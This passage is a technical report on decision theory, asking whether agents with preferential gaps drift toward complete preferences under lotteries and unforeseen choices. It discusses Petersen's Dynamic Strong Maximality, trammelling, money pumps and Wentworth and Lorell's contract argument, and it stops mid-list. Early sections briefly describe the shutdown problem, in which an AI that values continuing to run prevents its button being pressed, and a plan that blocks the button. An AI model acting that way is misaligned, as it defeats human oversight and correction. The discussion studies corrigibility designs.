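# Whether uncertainty and lotteries push agents with incomplete preferences toward complete ones

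## The question and the concepts it needs

Decision theory usually assumes that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This assumption is called completeness, and it is one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. An agent with incomplete preferences has preferential gaps, which are pairs of options where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

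Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether an agent can keep gaps in its preferences. Some argue that gaps lead the agent to pass up things it wants, so a capable agent or its designers will fill them in. Others argue that a little planning lets the agent avoid these losses while keeping its gaps. The dispute is fairly tractable when every option has a certain outcome and the agent knows every choice it will face. It is much harder when options are gambles and the agent does not know what choices lie ahead, as is normal for real agents.

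The answer matters for some proposals to build AI systems that people can shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the problem as the philosopher Elliott Thornley framed it. An agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under a few assumptions about its preferences, the agent chooses whichever of the resulting gambles it prefers, and if it thinks it can do more good running than switched off, it prevents anyone from pressing the button. Thornley proposes giving the agent preference gaps between futures in which it shuts down at different times, so that it has no preference between them to act on. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, aimed to show that an agent can have gaps like these without being worse off for it and without losing them. If the gaps closed after a year of use, the agent would acquire the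 preferences about its own shutdown that the design had excluded.

### Gaps and small improvements

A gap is easy to mistake for indifference because the agent might take either option in both cases. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending the axioms of expected utility theory, defines both using the relation "at least as preferred as". The agent is indifferent between X and Y when each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a gap between them when neither is at least as preferred as the other.

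The definitions alone do not show how to tell indifference from a gap in practice. Gustafsson points out that if we took an agent with complete preferences and merely relabelled every indifference as a gap, the agent would be no more exploitable than before, and the completeness axiom would have no practical content. The axiom gets its content from how agents respond to small changes. If one of two options is made slightly better, an agent who was indifferent between them will now prefer the improved option, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference. Someone choosing between two envelopes that each hold ten dollars will pick whichever one gets an extra dollar. Someone torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, to use Sartre's example, will not find that an extra dollar of army pay settles the choice.

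Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it relies on transitivity. If the agent were indifferent between X and Y and preferred an improved X to X, transitivity would commit it to preferring the improved X to Y. If the agent lacks that last preference, either its preferences are not transitive or it was not indifferent between X and Y. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out exactly which rationality conditions such an argument needs to reveal incompleteness. They also concluded that it need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice. Failing the test shows that an agent's preferences have a gap, but showing that the gap harms the agent requires a separate argument.

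### Two functions and three outcomes

The rest of this report uses one example, from *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). Two people, John and David, must agree on one pizza. Each has a utility function over toppings, and the pair prefers one pizza to another only if neither objects.

| Outcome | Topping | First function (John) | Second function (David) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mushroom | 2 | 1 |
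| A+ | pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| B | anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Written as pairs, A = (2,1), A+ = (3,2) and B = (1,3). The two functions need not belong to two people. They can equally describe a single agent that cares about two things and has no rate of exchange between them. The agent prefers one outcome to another when it scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one. So it prefers A+ to A. Between A and B it has a gap, because A is better on the first function and B on the second, and the same goes for A+ and B. This is the small-improvement test in numbers: raising A to A+ adds a full point on both functions and still does not get it past B. (A large enough improvement would. The agent prefers (2,4) to B.)

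No single utility function can reproduce this pattern. It would have to give A and B the same number, since the agent prefers neither, and B and A+ the same number for the same reason, which would make A and A+ equal too. A set of utility functions can reproduce the pattern, and using one is a standard approach. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that if completeness is dropped from a well-known system of axioms for choice under uncertainty, a set of expected utilities can represent the resulting preferences.

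A completion is a complete ranking that keeps every preference the agent already has and fills its gaps. Here it must keep A+ above A, but B can go above both, level with A+, between them, level with A, or below both. That makes five completions, the same number Petersen counts for another three-outcome case of this shape. Each can be produced by a weighted average of the two functions. With weight w on the first function and 1 − w on the second, the scores are 1 + w for A, 2 + w for A+ and 3 − 2w for B. B ranks first when w is below one third, between the other two when w is between one third and two thirds, and last when w is above two thirds. It ties with A+ at one third and with A at two thirds. Completing the agent's preferences therefore means fixing, at least roughly, an exchange rate between the two things it cares about.

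### What the next step does not show

A decision tree maps the choices an agent may face. The agent picks the branch at a choice node, chance determines it at a chance node, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at each choice node it might reach. A plan is dominated if the agent prefers another available plan to it.

The problematic decision tree has two choice nodes and no chance nodes. At the first node, the agent holds A and can either keep it, which ends the decision problem, or swap it for B. If it swaps, it reaches the second node, where it can keep B or trade it for A+. This is known in the literature as the single-sweetening money pump, because the second trade gives the agent a sweetened version of what it started with.

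Suppose the agent looks only at the next step. It compares A with B, finds a gap, and has no reason to move. If it keeps A, it ends with (2,1), although (3,2) was two steps away and better on both counts. Some agents always make this mistake. Wentworth and Lorell's pair, for example, turns down any trade that either member dislikes, so John vetoes the anchovy and the pair never gets to the pepperoni. An agent that resolves gaps by tossing a coin would make the mistake about half the time.

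The agent's preferences permit it either to keep A or to swap, so they don't require the mistake. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing if at some step the agent could rationally have done otherwise. Petersen uses this distinction to define two standards. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, so the agent that keeps A is not opportunistic.

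Looking ahead is enough to meet it. The tree contains three plans:

- keep A, for (2,1);
- swap and keep B, for (1,3);
- swap and trade up to A+, for (3,2).

The agent prefers the last of these to the first, so it rules out the first. It has a gap between the remaining two and may follow either. It never had to decide whether A+ is better than B. Thornley made this reply to Wentworth and Lorell in a comment, arguing that they consider only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto, and that its short-sightedness causes the problem. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, generalises the remedy. It lets the agent choose any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier.

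### Trammelling

The same remedy has a side effect when the improvement comes first. An agent starts with A+ and can keep it or swap it for B. If it swaps, it can then keep B or trade it for A. The agent rules out the plan that ends in A because it could have had A+, so once it has swapped, it must refuse A. Yet it has a gap between A and B, and might have taken either if offered just those two. An observer who repeatedly saw only the second choice would conclude that the agent prefers B to A.

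The worry about trammelling is that an agent that meets enough trees of this kind might end up with a fixed answer to every comparison it used to leave open. Petersen, in an exchange with Wentworth in the comments under his article, defines trammelling as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice, so that the agent comes to act as if its gaps were filled. The refusal of A is not trammelling by that definition, because the agent was choosing among plans, and the plan ending in A was impermissible before it made a move. The other two plans were both permissible at the outset. If the agent faces a fresh choice between A and B, in a tree without A+, it may again take either.

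Gustafsson would object earlier, at the refusal itself. By the second node A+ is gone. That the agent once turned it down is a sunk cost, and only the options still open should guide the choice, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. On his view nothing at the second node rules out taking A, so the error must lie in the first step: a rational agent would not have swapped, since swapping could end badly and could not end in anything it prefers to A+. But this caution has a price of its own, and he uses it to build a forcing pump. Write a minus sign for a slightly worse version of an outcome. The agent meets up to four choices in a row:

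1. stop with A−, or go on;
2. stop with A−−, or go on;
3. stop with B, or go on;
4. take A or B−.

The agent's choices can be worked out backwards from the fourth node, where a gap means it might choose either option. Going on from the third node therefore risks B−, so the cautious agent would stop there with B. The second node is then a choice between A−− and B, which is another gap. Going on from the first node therefore risks A−−, so the cautious agent stops at once with A−. It has paid to avoid a tree in which A was available for free.

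An agent that compares whole plans and remembers the options it has passed up does not pay. It rules out the endings A−, A−− and B−, continues past the first two nodes, and ends with B or A. The disagreement is over whether a later choice may depend on an option that is no longer available. Gustafsson's principle that it may not has force if the question is what rationality requires of a person. The principle matters less to someone designing a machine, because a charge of irrationality does not settle whether a system could follow the remembering rule or would keep following it, which is what the designer wants to know.

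### Gambles and unforeseen choices

Everything so far has taken place in small trees that the agent can read from end to end. Real situations add two things.

One of these concepts is risk. A lottery is an option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a fair coin toss between A and B. In the set-of-utilities model, the agent calculates the lottery's expected utility on each function separately and compares the results as before. The coin toss comes to (1.5, 2). It is worse than A on the first function and better on the second, while it is better than B on the first and worse on the second, so the agent has a gap between the toss and each of its prizes. This example does not show that lotteries always inherit the gaps of their outcomes, or that a plan with several chance nodes is as easy to vet as a plan with none. The model is also only one way to extend incomplete preferences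 to lotteries. An agent could follow a more cautious principle that leaves more pairs of lotteries unranked.

The other is ignorance of future choice nodes. The planner escaped the single-sweetening pump because it foresaw the offer of A+. Petersen considers a planner that does not foresee A+ and believes that nothing would follow a swap to B. It may well keep A, learn afterwards that A+ was coming, and regret its choice. He attributes the regret to the missing information, not to the gap in the planner's preferences, since an agent that was indifferent between A and B could make the same choice and regret it too. That seems right for a single surprise, but it is less reassuring for an agent that only ever receives offers it could not have listed in advance.

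An agent that doesn't know which trades it will meet may still give each possible trade a probability, in which case the unknown offers become chance nodes in a larger decision tree. Or it may be unaware of a possibility and have no credence in it, so the tree grows when the possibility turns up. Petersen proves limits on trammelling for some cases of unawareness. For the case with probabilities, he argues that no trammelling occurs, but warns sceptical readers to treat this as a conceptual argument rather than a formal result.

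### Exploited, completed, or only apparently complete

Much of the argument between the two camps has run together three questions that can have different answers.

An agent can be exploited if some decision tree leads it to end up following one plan when it prefers another plan it could have followed. Proofs about dominated plans bear on whether this can happen, but they may succeed without answering the other questions.

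Whether an agent's gaps close depends on what it would accept. The agent still has its gap between A and B if it could choose either when offered the two afresh. The gap closes when the agent's earlier choices leave only one of the two options permissible. On Petersen's account, this is what matters for Thornley's design, because an agent that finds several futures permissible does not mind which of them becomes more likely, and so has no motive to tamper with the button.

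Wentworth argues that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the trammelling has happened at time zero. If the plan involves blocking the button, the operators are no safer because another plan was also permissible. Petersen grants that permissibility is not sufficient for a safe agent, and says that safety also depends on other parts of Thornley's proposal. But he denies that the choice of a plan reveals a ranking. An agent offered A, A+ and B together will take A+ or B. If taking B showed a strict preference for B over A+, the agent would have to take B next time as well, and it might not.

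Enough choices can expose a gap. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a paper on choice under uncertainty, notes that Eliaz and Ok (2006) weakened the usual consistency condition on choice data so that an incomplete preference could account for the data. In the running example, the gap would show if an agent sometimes chose A and sometimes B when offered A and B, sometimes chose A+ and sometimes B when offered A+ and B, and never chose A when A+ was available. No complete ranking produces that pattern. But a single pass through a tree gives only one choice at each node. If an agent finishes the single-sweetening tree with B, its choices fit the completion with B on top, and if it finishes with A+, they fit the completion with B in the middle. To distinguish either agent from one that had a complete ranking all along, an observer has to run the tree again or know what else the agent would have accepted.

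## What planning ahead guarantees when chance events are added

In a tree without chance nodes, every plan leads to a single outcome, so an agent can compare plans by their outcomes. With chance nodes, a plan leads to a lottery, and the agent learns part of the result before it has finished choosing. A plan that looked fine at the start can then look better or worse. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that an agent with preferential gaps can still avoid dominated plans in such trees. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the agent values lotteries, how it follows its plans, and whether it knows the structure of the tree.

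### How Petersen models plans and preferences

Petersen takes his decision trees from the economist Peter Hammond, who gave them a standard form in 1988. Each tree has finitely many nodes, and at each chance node the agent assigns a credence to every node that might come next.

A plan in such a tree is a bundle of if-then instructions. At a chance node it assigns a continuation to every possible result, for example "if heads, keep B; if tails, trade it". To value a plan at a chance node, the agent takes the value of each continuation, weights it by the probability of the result that leads there, and adds up:

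V(plan) = Σ P(result, given the plan) × V(continuation after that result)

Petersen calls this assumption Material Planning. An agent with complete preferences has one function V, and the formula gives ordinary expected value. An agent with incomplete preferences has a set of such functions, and finds one plan at least as good as another when it scores at least as high under every function in the set.

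The set comes from the philosopher Richard Bradley's 2017 theorem. Bradley starts from preferences over propositions, which can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" and can always be divided more finely. He assumes that some complete and transitive ranking extends these preferences and meets two technical conditions. He then derives a unique set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a desirability function, that contains every pair that fits the preferences. The desirability of "X or Y", for exclusive X and Y, is the average of their desirabilities weighted by their probabilities.

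Bradley's pairs can differ in their probabilities as well as their desirabilities. Petersen simplifies the analysis by giving his agent one probability function and many desirability functions. Nau allows more variety, since the utilities in his set may depend on the state of the world, and he guarantees only that at least one member of the set can be separated into a probability and a utility. In the pizza example, Petersen's John and David agree about the odds and disagree only about toppings. Petersen's results don't cover an agent that is also undecided about the odds.

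Petersen has revised this work since 2023. He refers readers of the original post to the new version for exact statements and proofs of everything except the results on trammelling, and says that he left most of the post's text unchanged. Petersen (2024) announced three results for an Oxford economics seminar: standard choice rules with backward induction do not guarantee consistency over time for agents with gaps; another rule does, even under uncertainty and without requiring transitivity; and there is a limit to how far that rule can make the agent look complete. Petersen lists an article, "Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom", as forthcoming in the journal *Theory and Decision*, and it is probably the final form of the same project. Its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, describes the most permissive rule of its kind for preferences that are incomplete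 but transitive. If the article is the successor, it assumes transitivity, which the earlier version mostly did without.

### Strong Maximality and DSM

The usual rule for an agent with gaps is Maximality, which permits any option to which the agent prefers no other. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed a stricter rule called Strong Maximality. Given a menu of options S, the agent proceeds as follows:

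1. Remove every option to which it prefers another option in S. Call what remains S₀.
2. Remove from S₀ every option that it finds exactly as good as one already removed. Call what remains S₁.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing more drops out.

Strong Maximality also rules out any option that is no better than one the agent has rejected, and permits everything left. This extra step matters only when preferences are not transitive. Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, prefers Z to Y, and has a gap between X and Z. Maximality permits X, but Strong Maximality does not, because X is no better than Y, which the agent has rejected. Bradley argues that rationality requires an agent with gaps to satisfy only Suzumura consistency, not transitivity. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if, whenever each option in a series is at least as preferred as the next and the last is at least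 as preferred as the first, none of those preferences is strict. Bradley shows that Strong Maximality always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences are consistent in this sense.

In the set-of-utilities model, two options are equally good only when they score the same on every utility function, so anything the agent prefers to one it also prefers to the other. Preferences are also transitive, and the second step never removes an option, so Strong Maximality is equivalent to Maximality.

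DSM applies Strong Maximality to plans and adds a memory. A plan p is permissible at a node when

- (a) p is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node, and
- (b) at no earlier node did the agent prefer some other acceptable plan to the one that p continues.

The plan in (b) need not still be available. Short statements of DSM mention only "other such plans", so they can be read more narrowly, as requiring that the plan still be available. On that reading, an agent that had given up A+ for B could then trade B for A, and Petersen's results would fail.

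An example of DSM with a chance node uses the outcomes A = (2,1), A+ = (3,2) and B = (1,3), plus A− = (1.5, 0.5), which is slightly worse than A on both functions and still has a gap with B. The agent holds A and can either keep A or give it up to spin a wheel. Three times in four, the wheel gives the agent A− and there are no further choices. One time in four, the agent may choose between B and A+.

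| Plan | What it yields | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A for certain | 2 | 1 |
| Spin, and take B after a win | ¼ B, ¾ A− | 1.375 | 1.125 |
| Spin, and take A+ after a win | ¼ A+, ¾ A− | 1.875 | 0.875 |

The agent prefers keeping A to spinning for A+, so it rules that plan out. It has a preferential gap between keeping A and spinning for B, so it may do either.

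Suppose the agent spins and wins. It has a gap between B and A+, so (a) permits both. But (b) rules out A+, because at the first node the agent preferred keeping A to spinning for A+, so it has to take B. This is strange, since A+ is better than the A that the agent gave up. The agent turns down A+ because taking it would complete a plan that mostly ends in A−, when it could have kept A. An agent that spun a thousand times and took A+ after every win would do worse on both functions than one that never spun.

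### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

DSM specifies which plans are acceptable at a node, but not how the agent treats its own future choices. Decision theorists have not agreed on how an agent should treat them, so Petersen considers three kinds of agent and proves separate results for the first two.

At every node, a naive agent looks ahead, chooses an acceptable plan afresh and takes that plan's first step. If it uses Strong Maximality alone, it can spin the wheel intending to take B, win, then reconsider and take A+. It has then followed a dominated plan, even though none of its choices looked wrong at the time. With DSM, it can safely reconsider as often as it likes, because by (b) it will reach the same answer each time.

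A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses its first step accordingly. It does this by backward induction, starting from the last choices in the tree and working towards the first. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, credits the general approach to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s, and notes that theorists usually interpret it as a game between one person's successive selves. Gaps get in its way, because backward induction needs to know what the agent will do at the last node, and with a gap there is no single answer. Petersen borrows a fix from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent splits the problem, solves the rest of the tree once for each choice it might make at the last node, and then compares the solutions. For the wheel this gives:

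- if it would take B after a win, it may keep A or spin;
- if it would take A+ after a win, it should keep A.

After comparing these, the agent either keeps A or spins with a plan to take B. If it wins, it sticks to the plan unless it has what Rabinowicz calls "a positive reason for deviation", and a gap in its preferences is not such a reason.

A resolute agent settles on a plan and carries it out even if it would prefer to do something else at a later node. The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced this principle, and AI alignment researchers discuss an informal version of it as "updatelessness". Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, because they by construction never carry out a plan they ranked below another at the start.

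DSM requires less than this. It never makes the agent choose an option when the agent currently prefers another, and only narrows the choice among acceptable options. Gustafsson, who devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, would still object. When the agent turns down A+ in the wheel tree, it does so because of A, which it can no longer have, and his principle of Decision-Tree Separability forbids choosing on that basis.

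### What the propositions prove

Petersen first shows that, when everything is certain, a naive agent using DSM can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others. Proposition 3 extends the result to chance nodes. It rests on three assumptions:

- Material Planning, the weighted sum above;
- Preference Stability, which means that the agent's ranking of two plans does not change as it moves through the tree;
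- Plan-Independent Probabilities, which means that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

Given these conditions, a plan is permissible at one node if and only if its continuation is permissible at the next. The agent therefore never has to abandon a permissible plan partway through, and is never permitted to do something it had earlier ruled out.

Much of the proposition follows from the first assumption. Suppose an acceptable plan included, after some chance event, a continuation x when the agent would prefer y. Replacing x with y would change the plan's score on each function by the probability of the event times the difference between y's score and x's. That change is never negative and is positive on at least one function, provided the event has some chance of happening. The agent would therefore prefer the altered plan, so the original would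 not be acceptable. An acceptable plan thus contains no continuation that the agent will want to reject later. This covers one direction of the proposition, and clause (b) of DSM covers the other.

The argument works because, on every function, the agent values a lottery by adding up the values of its parts. Proposition 3 gives no guarantee for an agent that compares lotteries more cautiously, because that agent might prefer y to x and still have no preference between the two plans that contain them.

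The assumption about probabilities can fail too. Suppose a predictor controls the wheel, and the agent chooses between A and A+ after a win. If the predictor expects the agent to take A, the agent wins for certain. If it expects the agent to take A+, the agent wins one time in four and otherwise gets A−. Planning to take A is worth (2,1), and planning to take A+ is worth (1.875, 0.875), so before spinning the agent prefers the plan that ends in A. Once it has won, it prefers A+, so a naive agent plans to take A and then takes A+. Gaps don't cause this problem, since A and A+ are comparable and an agent with complete preferences would have the same trouble. Petersen makes this point about the restriction in general.

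He removes the restriction by switching to sophisticated agents, and here he runs into a difficulty of their own. Proposition 4 shows that Strong Maximality with backward induction, splitting included, does not always keep a Suzumura-consistent agent from passing up a sure gain. A small tree makes the reason visible. The agent can stop with X, or go on and choose among W, Y and Z. It prefers Y to W and Z to X, is indifferent between W and Z, and has gaps everywhere else. Working backwards:

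1. At the second node it removes W, because it prefers Y.
2. It removes Z as well, because Z is no better than W.
3. Only Y is left, so at the first node the agent compares X with Y, finds a gap, and may stop with X.

But the agent preferred Z to X and could have had Z. Backward induction had eliminated Z, the only option that would have ruled out X, before X came up for comparison. Petersen traces the failure to two features: backward induction makes only local comparisons, and Strong Maximality violates a condition called Set Expansion. Under Strong Maximality, two options can both be acceptable on a short menu while only one of them stays acceptable when the menu grows. Here X and Y are both acceptable when they are the only options, but only Y is acceptable when W and Z are also available.

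An agent with transitive preferences avoids the harm in this tree. If it prefers Y to W and finds W and Z equally good, it also prefers Y to Z, and therefore to X, so it would not stop. This fits research on imprecise probabilities. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) deals with agents whose preferences have gaps because they have a range of probabilities, whereas Petersen's agents have a range of values. It shows that working backwards and comparing whole plans give the same answer under Maximality, and also under a rule that permits whatever is best on at least one probability function in the range. The other rules it examines lack this property. Proposition 4 therefore describes a danger that agents following the set-of-utilities model do not face, although it is real for the wider class of agents that Petersen wanted to cover.

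DSM avoids the problem because clause (a) tests X against every plan available at the first node, including the one ending in Z. More generally, Proposition 6 states that, given Material Planning and Preference Stability, an agent that uses DSM with backward induction finds a plan permissible at one node exactly when it finds it permissible at the next, whether or not probabilities depend on plans. This holds even in Sequential Transparent Newcomb, a puzzle due to Bryan Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus in which what the agent encounters depends on a prediction of how it will respond.

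Proposition 6 concerns only the best *feasible* plans, meaning those the agent would really follow through on, as Petersen acknowledges in a note. This makes the guarantee weaker than it may sound. In the example with the predictor, a sophisticated agent foresees that it would take A+ after a win, so it values the spin at (1.875, 0.875). The tree also contains a plan worth (2,1), which the agent prefers but cannot trust itself to carry out. A resolute agent would get the (2,1). The claim that an agent with incomplete preferences never follows a dominated plan in trees like these therefore holds only if the comparison excludes infeasible plans, though the same is true for agents with complete preferences.

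Petersen makes earlier and later choices agree by letting what an agent may do now depend on its history, which is another drawback of DSM. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) studies rules for which what is permitted in one part of a tree does not depend on the tree around it. Almost no rule except maximising expected utility has this property in general, although others can have it if one restricts the tree or the rule. DSM lacks it, because an agent may choose either B or A+ when that choice stands alone, but only one of them after a spin of the wheel. To predict the choice, an observer has to know which options the agent passed up earlier as well as which are available now.

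Wentworth suspected that results of this kind depended on the trees being small, since a small tree in effect assigns zero probability to most of the trades an agent might meet. Petersen replied that his proofs put no limit on a tree's size or complexity. This answers the point about size, but the proofs still require the agent to have a tree in mind that covers what may happen, with a probability for each branch.

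### Options the agent never considered

Petersen models unawareness, where the agent has no credence at all about a future choice, as a tree that grows. The agent reaches what it thought was the end of a path and discovers a choice node with branches of its own.

Two agents can each keep A+ or swap it for B. The first gives some probability to later being offered A in exchange for B, so it plans from the start to refuse, and Petersen does not count the refusal as trammelling. The second is unaware of that possible offer and thinks a swap to B is final. It swaps and is then offered A, without ever having made a plan for choosing between A and B. If it now has to refuse A, its earlier choice has settled a comparison that it had left open, and Petersen does count this as trammelling.

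Proposition 7 says that growth does no damage in trees without chance nodes if it rearranges the branches but introduces no new outcomes. Any outcome the agent could acceptably have aimed for at the start remains acceptable in the larger tree, and the agent's choice among such outcomes stays open. For example, if the unaware agent swaps A+ for B and then discovers that it can swap back, it may keep B or return to A+.

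Petersen extends his rule to cover new outcomes. Under Global-DSM, an option is permissible after the tree has grown if it is strongly maximal among those now available and the agent never previously knew of something better it could have had. The rule ignores what might have turned up on branches the agent did not take, because the agent can no longer reach them and including them would sometimes leave the rule with no verdict. Petersen also has to assume transitivity again. He shows that without it, an agent can end up somewhere that is not acceptable in the full tree, even though growth has added nothing better than what was there before.

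Global-DSM makes the unaware agent refuse A, since it knew of A+. Petersen accepts this and sets out to limit it. Proposition 8 says that, with transitive preferences and no chance nodes, the agent's choice stays open whenever the available options all have gaps between them and no option anywhere is better than any of them. Proposition 9 turns this into a count. It requires that comparability be transitive as well, so that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The proof then goes as follows:

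1. Sort all the options into comparability classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two options in different classes.
2. Take the best option in each class.
3. Nothing in its own class is better than it, and nothing in another class is comparable to it, so the agent prefers nothing to it.
4. Global-DSM can therefore never rule it out, and when the best options of several classes are on offer, the agent may choose any of them.

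So the agent's choice always stays open among at least as many options as there are classes. In the running example, the classes are {A, A+} and {B}, and the choice between A+ and B always stays open. Petersen illustrates this with options that each have a kind and an amount, where the agent compares amounts only within a kind. However long the agent operates, it can choose freely among the largest amounts of each kind.

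He describes this as a permanent upper bound on how far the agent's preferences can fill in. The proposition gives a lower bound on what stays open, and that bound applies only to the top of each class. An agent that has passed up A+ must refuse A whenever B is available, for as long as the same tree keeps growing, and there is no point under Global-DSM after which A+ stops counting. If every later A-type offer is slightly worse than the best one it missed, the agent will choose B each time and will look very much like an agent that prefers B.

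Transitive comparability is also a strong assumption. It holds for A, A+ and B but fails once the menu includes a pizza worth (2,4), because the agent prefers that pizza to both A and B but cannot compare A with B. Petersen himself says that what matters is whether gaps disappear in a way that makes a difference, and that this depends on the agent's preferences and the decision trees it faces.

### Unawareness in trees with chance nodes

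Petersen sorts the possible cases by what the agent knows about the tree and by whether the tree contains chance nodes. He represents an agent that is uncertain about the tree's shape as facing a known tree with extra chance nodes, so he doesn't need a separate category for it.

| What the agent knows | Choice nodes only | Choice and chance nodes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | No trammelling (conceptual argument) | No trammelling (conceptual argument) |
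| Part of it; growth adds no new outcomes | No trammelling (Proposition 7) | Not analysed |
| Part of it; growth adds new outcomes | Bounded trammelling (Propositions 8 and 9) | Not analysed |

He left the two remaining cells for later work, saying he suspected they would not meaningfully change his conclusions. He also noted that theorists have no satisfactory general account of choice under unawareness, even for complete preferences. When he announced results for his 2024 seminar, he included a bound on completion but did not mention these cases. These cases are arguably the closest to what a real agent faces, since it deals with both risks it can estimate and offers it never thought of.

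A small change turns the wheel tree into such a case. As far as the agent knows, it can either keep A or spin the wheel for a one-in-four chance of B and get A− otherwise. As before, it has a preferential gap between these two options. Suppose it spins, wins B, and then discovers that it can exchange B for A+. Does Global-DSM permit the exchange?

The rule forbids the exchange if the agent knew of something better that it could have had, but a chance node in the tree gives "better" two readings. On the first, the agent compares what it can get now with what it gave up. It prefers A+ to A, so it may take A+ or keep B. On the second, the agent compares the whole course of action with what it gave up. Spinning for A+ is worth (1.875, 0.875) and keeping A was worth (2, 1), so it must refuse A+ and stay with B. The two readings always agree in a tree without chance nodes, because a plan is worth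 exactly what it ends in, so Petersen did not have to choose between them.

His own standards support comparing whole courses of action. DSM does this when the agent is aware of everything, and he wants an agent to finish on an acceptable plan of the full tree if one is still available once the tree has grown. Here "spin and keep B" is such a plan, but "spin and take A+" is not. On this reading, however, the bound fails. The classes are {A−, A, A+} and {B}, whose best options are A+ and B. If Proposition 9 applied, the agent would have an open choice between those two, but it has none. The proof fails at its fourth step because the agent prefers nothing to A+ but does prefer something to the gamble that led to A+.

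How often the agent has to refuse A+ depends on the numbers. With these outcomes, it has to do so only if its chance of winning was between one fifth and one third. At one fifth or below, it would not have spun, and at one third or above, the gamble that ends in A+ is at least as good as keeping A. This range is fairly narrow, which gives Petersen's suspicion some support, but it is enough to show that the bound does not carry over unchanged.

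Comparing only what remains would preserve the bound in this tree, but not in every tree with chance nodes. Suppose a fourth pizza, C, is worth (1.5, 2.25). It has gaps with A, A+ and B, so it forms its own class, and the count of open options should be three. Now offer the agent B for certain or a ticket with even chances of A+ and B. The ticket is worth (2, 2.5) and has a gap with B. Suppose the agent takes B and then discovers that it can exchange B for C. It knew of the ticket and prefers it to C, so it must refuse the exchange, even though B and C have a gap between them and no pizza on the menu is better than C. The path it took has no chance node, so both readings give this result.

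Sorting lotteries into classes along with outcomes does not repair the count, because the proof then fails at its first step. The agent prefers both A+ and the ticket to A but has a gap between A+ and the ticket, so comparability is no longer transitive and the classes do not exist.

Proposition 8 holds up better because it doesn't use classes. If the agent compares only what remains, and if every lottery as well as every outcome counts among the options that might beat a given one, the argument still shows that unbeaten options stay open. In the set-of-utilities model, an outcome is sure to be unbeaten if it ranks strictly first under some weighting that gives every utility function positive weight, the same kind of weighting used to work out the completions of the agent's preferences. No lottery over the same outcomes can beat it, because under that weighting every lottery includes some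 chance of a lower-ranked outcome. A+ and B pass this test and C does not, so two options stay open rather than the three implied by counting classes.

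## Not knowing which trades will be offered

An agent usually has some idea which trades it might be offered and how likely each one is, but does not know which it will get. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with preferential gaps can do badly in this situation, and that it would do better by its own standards if it filled some of those gaps in advance.

Wentworth used to think otherwise. He had asked what utility function the world's financial markets maximise, and concluded that a market of traders can be impossible to exploit even if it maximises nothing, because its preferences have gaps. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, persuaded him that this was wrong, since traders can sign contracts with one another as well as swap goods. Soares gives his account in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which reconstructs a public debate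 between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky and a conversation the next morning. Wentworth and Soares took the argument no further for over a year. Then Thornley proposed using gaps to keep AI systems shutdownable, which gave Wentworth a reason to write it up.

### A contract between John and David

In the model, John and David receive a few offers to swap the pizza they hold for one with a randomly chosen topping. John vetoes any trade from mushroom (A) to anchovy (B), and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni (A+).

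These vetoes can leave the pair worse off even if it never receives both offers in a row. Suppose a fair coin determines which situation the pair is in. On heads, it holds A and can swap it for B. On tails, it holds B and can swap it for A+. In both situations, it has a gap between what it holds and what it is offered. It has four possible plans.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | First function | Second function |
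|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A | B | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept only B for A | B | B | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only A+ for B | A | A+ | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | B | A+ | 2 | 2.5 |

Accepting both swaps beats refusing both by half a point on each function. The agent ends up with B half the time under either plan, but the rest of the time it has A+ where it would have had A. Every other pair of plans has a gap. (Neither result of the coin gives the refusing agent something worse than the accepting agent gets. Whether refusal is still irrational is a question about gambles in general, which Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, take up.)

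John and David can secure the gain by signing a contract before the coin lands. John gives up his veto on swapping A for B, and in return David gives up his veto on swapping B for A+.

This simple contract works only if the two offers are about equally likely. Suppose heads comes up one time in four. Refusing both swaps is now worth (1.25, 2.5) and accepting both is worth (2.5, 2.25). David would lose by signing, because he would give up anchovy three times for every time he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. Once the pair has signed, a random draw settles whether John gives up his veto, and another settles whether David does. Write p for the probability that the pair will accept B for A, and r for the probability that it will accept A+ for B. The aim is to keep B as frequent as it would have been without a contract:

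1. B becomes more frequent as p rises and less frequent as r rises, and it changes continuously in both cases.
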